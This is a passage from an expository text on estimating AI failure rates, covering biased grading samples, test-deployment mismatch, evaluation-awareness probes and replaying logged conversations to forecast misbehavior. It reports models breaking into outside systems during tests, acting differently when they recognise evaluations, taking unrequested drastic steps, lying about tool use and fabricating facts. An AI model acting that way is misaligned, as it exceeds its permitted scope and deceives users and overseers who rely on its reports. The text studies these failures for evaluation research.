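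This guarantee no longer holds when the selection probabilities are unknown. Users' complaints and automatic flags often determine which conversations reach a human grader. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with PRISM, a dataset in which users rated every response they received from language models. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analyzed the sample as if it were random. More ratings did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. If a model fails 5% of the time and its failures are twice as likely as its other answers to reach a grader, the graded sample will have a failure rate of about 9.5%, however large it is.

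Adding a judge model's scores would not fix this. *Prediction-powered inference* averages the judge's scores over all the inputs, then corrects that average using the differences between human grades and judge scores in the graded sample. It has the same form as the doubly robust estimator. If the selection probabilities are known, the estimate is consistent no matter how poor the judge is, but if they are unknown, the correction comes from an unrepresentative sample.

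Dobi and colleagues have sampled posts with known probabilities in daily production at Pinterest for over a year. An existing safety classifier gives each post a risk score $s$. In the standard configuration, a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views times $(s+\varepsilon)$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps every viewed post eligible. The views cancel when the analysts reweight the sample, so each sampled post counts in proportion to $1/(s+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a post with a score of 0.04 counts ten times as much as one with a score of 0.49. A few violations that the classifier scored as safe could therefore dominate the day's estimate. Pinterest's system flags such cases, and the researchers advise favoring high-risk posts only as far as the effective sample size allows.

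Oversampling can help find failures without making accuracy estimates worse. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 13 ways of choosing test cases for 17 fine-tuned code models, on tasks such as detecting vulnerabilities. Methods from statistical sampling made accuracy estimates more robust without being systematically worse at finding failures early. Measures of the model's uncertainty were good for finding failures, while features from its internal representations were more reliable for estimating accuracy. Results varied considerably between tasks and models.

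Known weights do not correct the grader's mistakes, which matter most when failures are rare. Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled posts. If it catches a share $r$ of true violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable posts, the measured rate is $r\theta+f(1-\theta)$ when the true rate is $\theta$. With a true rate of 0.1%, $r=0.9$ and $f=0.001$, the measured rate is about 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

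$$\theta=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{r-f}.$$

Dobi and colleagues estimate $r$ and $f$ from human labels on a random subset of the same weighted sample. Using a separate set of examples chosen for convenience could give the wrong correction, because the grader may make more mistakes on the posts that count most.

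## Where test prompts and deployment fail to overlap

The estimates for the three-category test apply when users send only coding, writing and medical prompts. Suppose the company also lets the model use tools, such as a browser or an email account, and 15% of deployment prompts call for them. The test has no such prompts. The other 85% have the same mix of categories as before, so the model fails on 5.1% of them. If it never fails on the tool-use prompts, its overall failure rate is 0.85 × 5.1% = 4.3%. If it always fails on them, the rate is 4.3% + 15% = 19.3%.

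No weighting of the 1,000 test prompts can narrow that range, because none of them involves tools. A larger test with the same three kinds of prompt would only estimate the two ends of the range more precisely. The weighted average would still be 5.1%, which is right only if the model also fails on 5.1% of tool-use prompts.

If similar models fail at tool use 5% to 20% of the time and are a fair comparison, the overall failure rate is between 5.1% and 7.3%. Grading even a few tool-use prompts is better than relying on that comparison. If evaluators grade 50 such prompts chosen at random from deployment and find 5 failures, the overall estimate is 5.8%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Most of that error still comes from having only 20 medical prompts.

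Evaluators first have to notice that a category is missing. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged in its September assessment that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope.

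### How far benchmarks are from real chats

One way to look for gaps is to compare the text of test prompts with that of deployment prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* took real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured their average similarity to test prompts in two ways.

| Measure | Benchmark prompts with one another | Benchmark prompts with real queries |
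|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.19 | 0.055 |

AdvBench and HarmBench cover a narrow range of text, but the averages don't show how much of deployment the benchmarks miss. Real queries range from recipes to Python errors, so two picked at random might be no more alike than a benchmark prompt and a real query. When whole sets of prompts were compared, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so combining them does not necessarily bring a test closer to deployment.

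The paper also argues, without relying on any measure of distance, that a test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only in the population the test prompts came from. With no failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the 95% upper limit for that population is 0.57%. But suppose the model fails on every prompt of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up 0.1% of the test population and 90% of deployment. A test of 520 prompts would still find no failures 59% of the time, even though the model would fail on 90% of the prompts users send. To draw any conclusion about deployment from the test, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the two populations.

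A limit on the importance weights is one such assumption. If outcomes are stable and no weight exceeds $B$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_T[Y]=\mathbb{E}_S[w(X)\,Y]\le B\,\mathbb{E}_S[Y].$$

The largest weight in the three-category example is 10. If all 1,000 test prompts had passed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.3% for the test population and ten times that, 3%, for deployment. The 3% limit allows for the worst case, in which every failure is medical. The 20 medical passes alone give nearly the same limit, 2.8%, which is the 13.9% upper limit on the medical failure rate multiplied by the one-fifth of deployment that is medical. The test has no tool-use prompts, so no finite $B$ exists for that category.

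Most of the real queries are ordinary, so the measured distances also don't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and the paper's author knows of none. The paper ranks building one above enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Detectors that separate tests from real use

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label complete trajectories (the full record of prompts, answers and tool calls) as either real use or a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of trajectories as tests in every group of traditional evaluations, from competition mathematics to tests for scheming, but only 5.38% of production conversations. It recognized tests mainly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The mislabeled production conversations came largely from users who were trying out the model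 or wanted help with school assignments.

A detector like this predicts which population a trajectory came from, so its output can be turned into weights. In the group with the weakest separation, it labeled 1.1% of test trajectories as real use, compared with 94.6% of production conversations. If the label were the only covariate, each of those test trajectories would get a weight of 0.946/0.011 = 86, and each of the others about 0.05. In a test of 1,000 trajectories, 11 would carry 95% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be 12. In a group where the detector labeled every trajectory as a test, none could represent ordinary use.

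Weighting on the label would be a mistake, though, if the features behind it have no more effect on failures than state of residence had in the Ohio trial and Texas registry example. If the model answers a medical question equally well with or without an exam layout, the evaluator can ignore layout and keep the original effective sample size of 331. If layout changes the failure rate, ignoring it biases the estimate, and including it leaves almost nothing to weight. The detector's accuracy is the same in both cases, and it may overstate how different the prompts are because the detector could also read the model's answers.

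Researchers have used *linear probes*, simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations, to look for the same distinction inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could separate benchmark prompts from real chats in all six open-weight models studied. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

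Some of these probes respond mainly to layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) fitted a probe to tell benchmark questions from real chats, then used a language model to rewrite real users' prompts as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. The probe labeled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. Rewriting the prompts in an academic tone without the test layout had almost no effect. The probe labeled none of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as tests, whereas *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that probes in a larger Llama model detected current safety evaluations.

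Devbunova trained a new probe on examples that separated layout from purpose, and it mislabeled only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts. The probe may have learned to recognize the source of the prompts rather than their purpose, since all of its real-use examples came from one dataset. Either way, an evaluator can remove a layout cue by reformatting the test, which is much easier than removing a difference in what the prompts ask for.

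### When the model recognizes the test

More worryingly, the model may recognize a test and act differently because of it. Recognition would then be a prediction error modifier, and the test would contain few or no trajectories in which the model took the situation for real use. An evaluator who left recognition out of the weights would see a conditional shift.

Williams and colleagues found explicit statements by GPT-5.2 that it was facing an alignment test in 1.2% of trajectories in one group of alignment evaluations and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in production. Reasoning about the oversight process, which they call metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76% of these test trajectories and in 0.12% of production conversations.

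Such statements are a poor measure of what a model recognizes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, identified 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Heidari and colleagues also found almost no relationship between their probes' scores on individual prompts and what the models wrote.

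Donnelly and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign in its reply whenever it recognized an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign gave them a known answer against which to test interpretability methods. Linear probes and two other kinds of method could not reliably predict the sign from the model's activations. An evaluator therefore can't yet record whether a model recognized an evaluation as a covariate, and so can't weight on it.

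Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes steering models toward or away from test awareness by altering their activations. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, safety-related behavior shifted by different amounts, and even in different directions, depending on the model. Either direction is plausible, since a model might refuse more harmful requests to pass the test, or comply with more of them because nobody would get hurt. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work in which adding or deleting statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

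Steering experiments are also hard to interpret, because a change in refusals after steering doesn't prove that recognizing the test had caused the refusals. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences. Fixing these neurons at their usual level for the other sentences almost eliminated the mentions and made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. But the loss of the mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. Preserving the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal restored about half of the lost refusals while the mentions stayed rare, so about half of the drop came from losing that contribution.

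### Making tests look like deployment

Another approach changes the prompts instead of the model. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) started with 371 role-play scenarios, most of which give the character a reason to lie. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven more natural versions of each and used a probe to pick the one that looked most like real use. Six models answered both the original and the chosen rewrite, and judge models classified every answer by comparing it with an honest and a deceptive example.

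| Model | Deceptive, before → after | Honest, before → after | Refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 350 → 204 | 21 → 83 | 0 → 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 → 204 | 23 → 72 | 12 → 95 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 205 → 97 | 24 → 141 | 142 → 133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 234 → 147 | 54 → 73 | 82 → 150 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 342 → 258 | 21 → 50 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 291 → 281 | 49 → 54 | 31 → 36 |

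Deception fell by about 25 percentage points on average. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to evaluation awareness, but their example rewrites also change the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. In the rewrite, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager. Claude 4.1 Opus made up an excuse in the first case and advised honesty in the second. Playing a dishonest character is different from advising a real person to lie, so the model could respond differently even if evaluation awareness played no role. The rewrites also weren't especially convincing, since the share that the probe classified as real use rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%.

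To isolate the effect of realism, researchers would have to hold the task fixed, for example by putting the same request for advice in both an exam layout and a casual message. The experiment still shows that role-play scores can predict poorly how a model advises users, whatever the reason.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied longer tests in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the tested model's environment. Before each of the auditor's moves, a copy of the tested model criticized several drafts of the move and chose the most realistic. The researchers then showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it ranked the audit as more realistic. If the audits imitated real use perfectly,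 the rate would be 50%.

| Tested model | Audit ranked more realistic, before → after | Concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | Rose |

The kind of misbehavior also changed. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to turn to. Those three conditions never occurred together in the more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6, however, more often went along with harmful requests when the auditor placed them inside routine work.

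These results don't show whether recognizing a test affected the models, because the scenarios had also become subtler and longer. Some had drifted from their purpose, most of all in the audits of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.73 for following their instructions, down from 0.88. For reweighting, why the models' behavior changed matters less than which features it changed with. The original audits differed from ordinary work in having blatant wrongdoing and no human to consult, and both features affected what the models did. Weights that balanced only the subject of the task would not have accounted for either feature.

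Making the tests realistic enough to remove the problem is still difficult. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with its original session. Even with the same task, neither of their two techniques alone brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%.

### New tools, adaptive attackers and rare failures

Deployment also changes after the test. Williams and colleagues list new applications, third-party tools, world events and the seasons among the causes, and warn against taking their results as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do. If tool use in the example grew from 15% to 40% of prompts, the failure rate's range would widen to 3.1% to 43.1%. Before a tool launches, the company has no records of its use and would have to guess even the 15%.

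Attackers change their prompts in response to the model. Suppose one attack phrasing in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards. Testing a random sample of phrasings would give a correct estimate of the failure rate, 0.1%. But an attacker who tried 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of finding one that works, and could then reuse it or post it online. The failure rate among attacks would rise sharply even though the model had not changed. A more useful estimand is the probability that an attacker with a certain skill and budget succeeds.

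The unit of evidence is then a whole attempt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. One trial can still be informative. If an attempt would succeed with probability 90% against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with the acceptable model. A benchmark used to distinguish a model failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a model failure to give equally strong evidence. But if the attempt would also succeed against the acceptable model 85% of the time, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely with the acceptable model. Estimating the 90% figure requires a reference model already known to be unsafe.

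A test can miss rare failures completely even when its prompts come from the right population. The paper calculates how often this would happen.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

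These figures assume independent prompts. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail them together. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of containing one. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting with weights, which works if someone can predict roughly where the failures are. Oversampling can't find a failure that only a new tool makes possible, because the old conversations contain no examples of it.

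### When the model has already seen the test

Test prompts can also stop representing deployment because the developer trained the model on them. The model may then do better on those prompts than on new ones with the same subject and difficulty, and weighting by subject would carry the inflated score into the estimate for deployment. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what an evaluator can learn in this situation from only the model's test outputs.

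Test prompts usually cover very little of what users send. Suppose two models both answer every test question correctly, but on all other inputs one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator sees identical outputs and has to give both models the same estimate. If the test inputs account for 20% of what users send, the true accuracies are 100% and 20%, so the estimate is at least 40 points off for one of the models. In effect, every input outside the test is an untested category. Talwar proves that if an evaluator can estimate accuracy from $k$ test inputs with an average error of $e$, then some set of at most $k$ inputs must cover all but a share $2e$ of the population. For an error of 2 points, that set has to cover 96%.

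Some populations are that concentrated, and Talwar proves that evaluation works for them even if the model has memorized the test. His example is a chatbot for a transit agency. Many users will ask the price of a monthly pass, and a memorized correct answer serves them well. Dropping the question because it appeared in the training data would make the test less representative. If $k$ inputs cover nearly the whole population, the number of test samples needed grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Another of his methods estimates the concentration from the sample and reports upper and lower limits valid for any population, though they are wide when the inputs are spread out.

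General chatbots are a harder case. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 tasks. But each task covers many different prompts, and counting it as one input assumes that the model does equally well on wordings it has seen and wordings it hasn't. That assumption could fail if the model has memorized the wordings it has seen. Up to 70% of prompts fall outside those tasks, which would also leave a very wide range of possible values for the model's overall performance.

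Fresh inputs help even when their correct answers are unknown, if the task has the right mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer to $x+r$ is always the sum of the correct answers to $x$ and $r$. The evaluator takes a test question $x$ with a known answer, picks a random $r$, asks the model about $r$ and $x+r$, and subtracts its answer for $r$ from its answer for $x+r$. The result matches the known answer if the model has learned the rule, but usually doesn't if the model only memorized the answer to $x$. Computer scientists call this *self-correction*, and Talwar shows that it allows accurate evaluation for several classes of functions, if the model is close to some function in the class. The evaluator still needs enough known answers to determine the rule, since a model could consistently follow a wrong one.

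Requests for medical advice have no such structure, so the evaluator has to collect new prompts and grade the answers. About 2,400 graded answers to randomly chosen deployment prompts are enough to estimate any failure rate to within 2 percentage points 95% of the time, however varied the prompts are.

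## Replaying logged conversations with a new model

An unreleased model has no deployment prompts yet, but its developer usually has logs of users' conversations with the previous model. Williams and colleagues study a method called *deployment simulation*, in which the new model answers messages from those logs. Its failure rate on them is the forecast of its failure rate after release.

### From an old log to a forecast

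The method has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before, and add them to the list.
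5. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior. The share of new replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe, received one, and then asked how many calories it contained. The prefix is the request, GPT-5.2's recipe and the question about calories. GPT-5.4 then answers that question as if it had written the recipe.

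The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (all "Thinking" versions). GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. All were rare in GPT-5.4's real conversations, with rates ranging from about 2 to about 320 per 100,000 replies.

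### Why the outputs need no weights

An evaluator could instead reuse the old model's graded replies, giving more weight to those the new model would be more likely than the old one to write. Two models rarely write the same long reply, so those weights could be extreme. Replay avoids this problem because every graded reply comes from the new model. But each new reply needs its own grade, since a user's complaint about the old reply doesn't apply to the new one.

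The inputs still come from the old deployment. Let $m(h)$ be the new model's failure rate on prefix $h$, and let $w(h)$ be that prefix's importance weight. If the simulation is otherwise perfect, then

$$\text{forecast}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[m(h)],\qquad \text{actual rate}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(h)\,m(h)].$$

Replay sets every input weight to 1, which assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. The developer can't estimate better weights from data, because the target conversations don't exist yet. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* found that natural changes in users' prompts were correlated with worse performance after deployment.

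### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, and covers only nine categories of disallowed content. The other assumes each misbehavior will be as common as it was with the previous model.

Across three releases, the rates in those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

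The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to how the researchers scored ties. In three of the 13 cases, all about extremism, neither model failed on any challenging prompt, so the Challenging Prompts baseline predicted no change and was counted as wrong. Without those cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the baseline in 7. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the baseline in 16. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which cover four of the 13 large changes, were made without knowledge of the outcomes.

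OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of 1.5 times. An error of that size means, for example, forecasting 15 failures per 100,000 replies when the true rate is 10, or 10 when it is 15. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 across three releases. Even a crude forecast can correlate highly with the actual rates, because some misbehaviors are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

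The planned test gave a similar result. It scored each forecast by the probability the forecast gave to the observed number of failures. Simulation beat the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test gave no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
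|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule gives common misbehaviors the most influence. The simulation's success on lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

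Simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favors simulation, because the first group contains only categories where the previous rate was off by at least that much, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. Still, repeating the previous rate can never predict a change, and a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have wanted to know that lying about tools would triple.

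The evidence that simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts is also modest. Simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory. They had also revised the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at its real failure rates. The revised forecasts initially seemed to do better than the previous rate (p = 0.20), but this was entirely due to a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, and simulation did slightly worse once the error was corrected.

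Replay can also reveal misbehavior that nobody thought to test for. In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. An automated audit of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have found this before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior and was obtained in retrospect.

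### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking also had the least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Either users' inputs had changed or the simulation did not reproduce how the model behaves in the real product.

To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment, which they could do only after release. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's failure rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for its rate on its own prefixes, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

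$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{changed inputs}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{imperfect simulation}}.$$

The first factor changes the inputs and keeps the simulation the same, and the second does the reverse. The second factor corresponds to the remainder in the comparison of external and trial controls, where outcomes differed even between patients with the same covariates. The two factors can offset each other. For example, if changed inputs doubled the forecast and the simulation halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

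The largest errors came mostly from imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation must therefore have caused an error of at least a factor of 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real product, a problem they have since fixed.

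If they are right, much of the error is easier to fix than it would be if it came from a change in users' behavior. But the limit of 2.5 times comes from a single release, and a new model that attracted new kinds of users could change the inputs much more.

Inputs also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. This suggests replaying only the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed the models' system prompts during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

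### Comparing one simulation with another

A developer can cancel some of the simulation's error by replaying both the old and new models on the same prefixes. If the simulation halves both models' harassment rates, the ratio between them is still right. Multiplying that ratio by the old model's real rate gives a corrected forecast for the new model.

Judged against the published rates for GPT-5.4, this correction improves the forecasts for four of the nine categories of disallowed content, worsens four and leaves one about the same. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate on its own prefixes was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in real use, so the correction raises the GPT-5.4 forecast from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, it lowers the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the actual 11.4. The simulation's bias evidently differed between the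 two models in some categories, and using a second simulated rate adds noise.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations in this way. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health than GPT-5.5. It tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the predicted changes could be due to chance.

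The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the results differed from real use by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since then, so those forecasts don't provide a second blind test alongside the one for GPT-5.4.

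### Simulating tools

Replay is hardest when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model produce the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, chosen from those with a complete record of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work and GPT-5.5 replayed the last turn. The simulator could use four sources of information:

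- the original conversation, including the tools' real responses
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

A GPT-5.4 judge then compared each simulated turn with the real one and guessed which was real. With all four sources, it mistook the simulated turn for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them; a perfect simulation would score 50%. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4, its rates of misbehavior were also similar to those in real use, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works.

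The original conversation helps most when the new model makes similar tool calls. A model that tries a new way around a security control may need a tool response that nobody has recorded. These cases are especially important for safety, and a high average realism score is weak evidence that the responses in them are realistic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's simulated turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge mistook the simulated turn for the real one 42.6% of the time, so it could tell simulated turns from real ones slightly better than chance.

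Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so Astra may mention tests more often than they do. The simulation may also have contained signs that it wasn't real. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol on the tasks in which neither model mentioned an evaluation. Stated awareness is therefore less likely to explain the difference, though Astra could have recognized other simulations without saying so.

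### Later turns and excluded users

A replay normally ends after one new reply, but in real use that reply would affect what the user writes next. If a new model is warmer than the old one, for example, some users may confide in it more, and after ten turns the conversation may be unlike any in the old logs.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. The error decomposition is also somewhat reassuring. The "changed inputs" factor captures much of this effect, because GPT-5.4's own prefixes include its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, and that factor never exceeded about 2.5. An error of that size could still matter for emotional reliance, in which the model encourages unhealthy dependence. The actual rate was 32.1 per 100,000 replies, about three times the forecast of 10.6, so the simulation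 must also have caused at least part of the error.

A model can also play the user and respond to each new reply. OpenAI does this in its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and grades every reply instead of only the last. In the mental health test, 99.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, up from 82.0% for GPT-5.5. The replay forecast also predicted an improvement. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use. For long-running agents, OpenAI recommends tests that match real tasks in length.

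The logs also leave out many conversations. The ChatGPT study excluded users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, employees, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, and conversations with attached files. The check after release had the same exclusions, so it could not test whether the forecast held for all use. Suppose the failure rate is 50 per 100,000 in the included conversations and 150 per 100,000 in the excluded ones, which make up 40% of use. The overall rate is then 90, but both the forecast and the check would show 50.

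Weighting could help if the excluded users differed only in what they ask about, but it could not account for conversations with attached files, because the sample contains none.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't replay a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested a public alternative, the dataset described in *WildChat* (2024). It contains 1 million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when the service used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

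The researchers replayed the final turn of 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. Using WildChat, the researchers also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. So WildChat is a rough guide to ordinary chats, despite its age.

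Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models by adding o3 and GPT-5. They also checked how much an auditor loses without access to a model's private reasoning, as Williams and colleagues had done for three models. The table shows the average error for misaligned behavior.

| | Williams and colleagues (three models) | Sheahan and Carroll (five models) |
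|---|---|---|
| Grader sees the reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Grader doesn't see it | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

The loss was modest on average, and in the three-model study it could have been due to chance. It was larger for some behaviors. In the five-model study, hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing what the model was unsure about.

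Forecasts from WildChat were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table, which has only eight categories of misaligned behavior, including these six, and gives an average error of 3.6 times across all eight. The figure may come from raw ratios, which become very large when a behavior almost never appears in one of the datasets. Forecasts for the six categories were also significantly worse under a separate scoring rule, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

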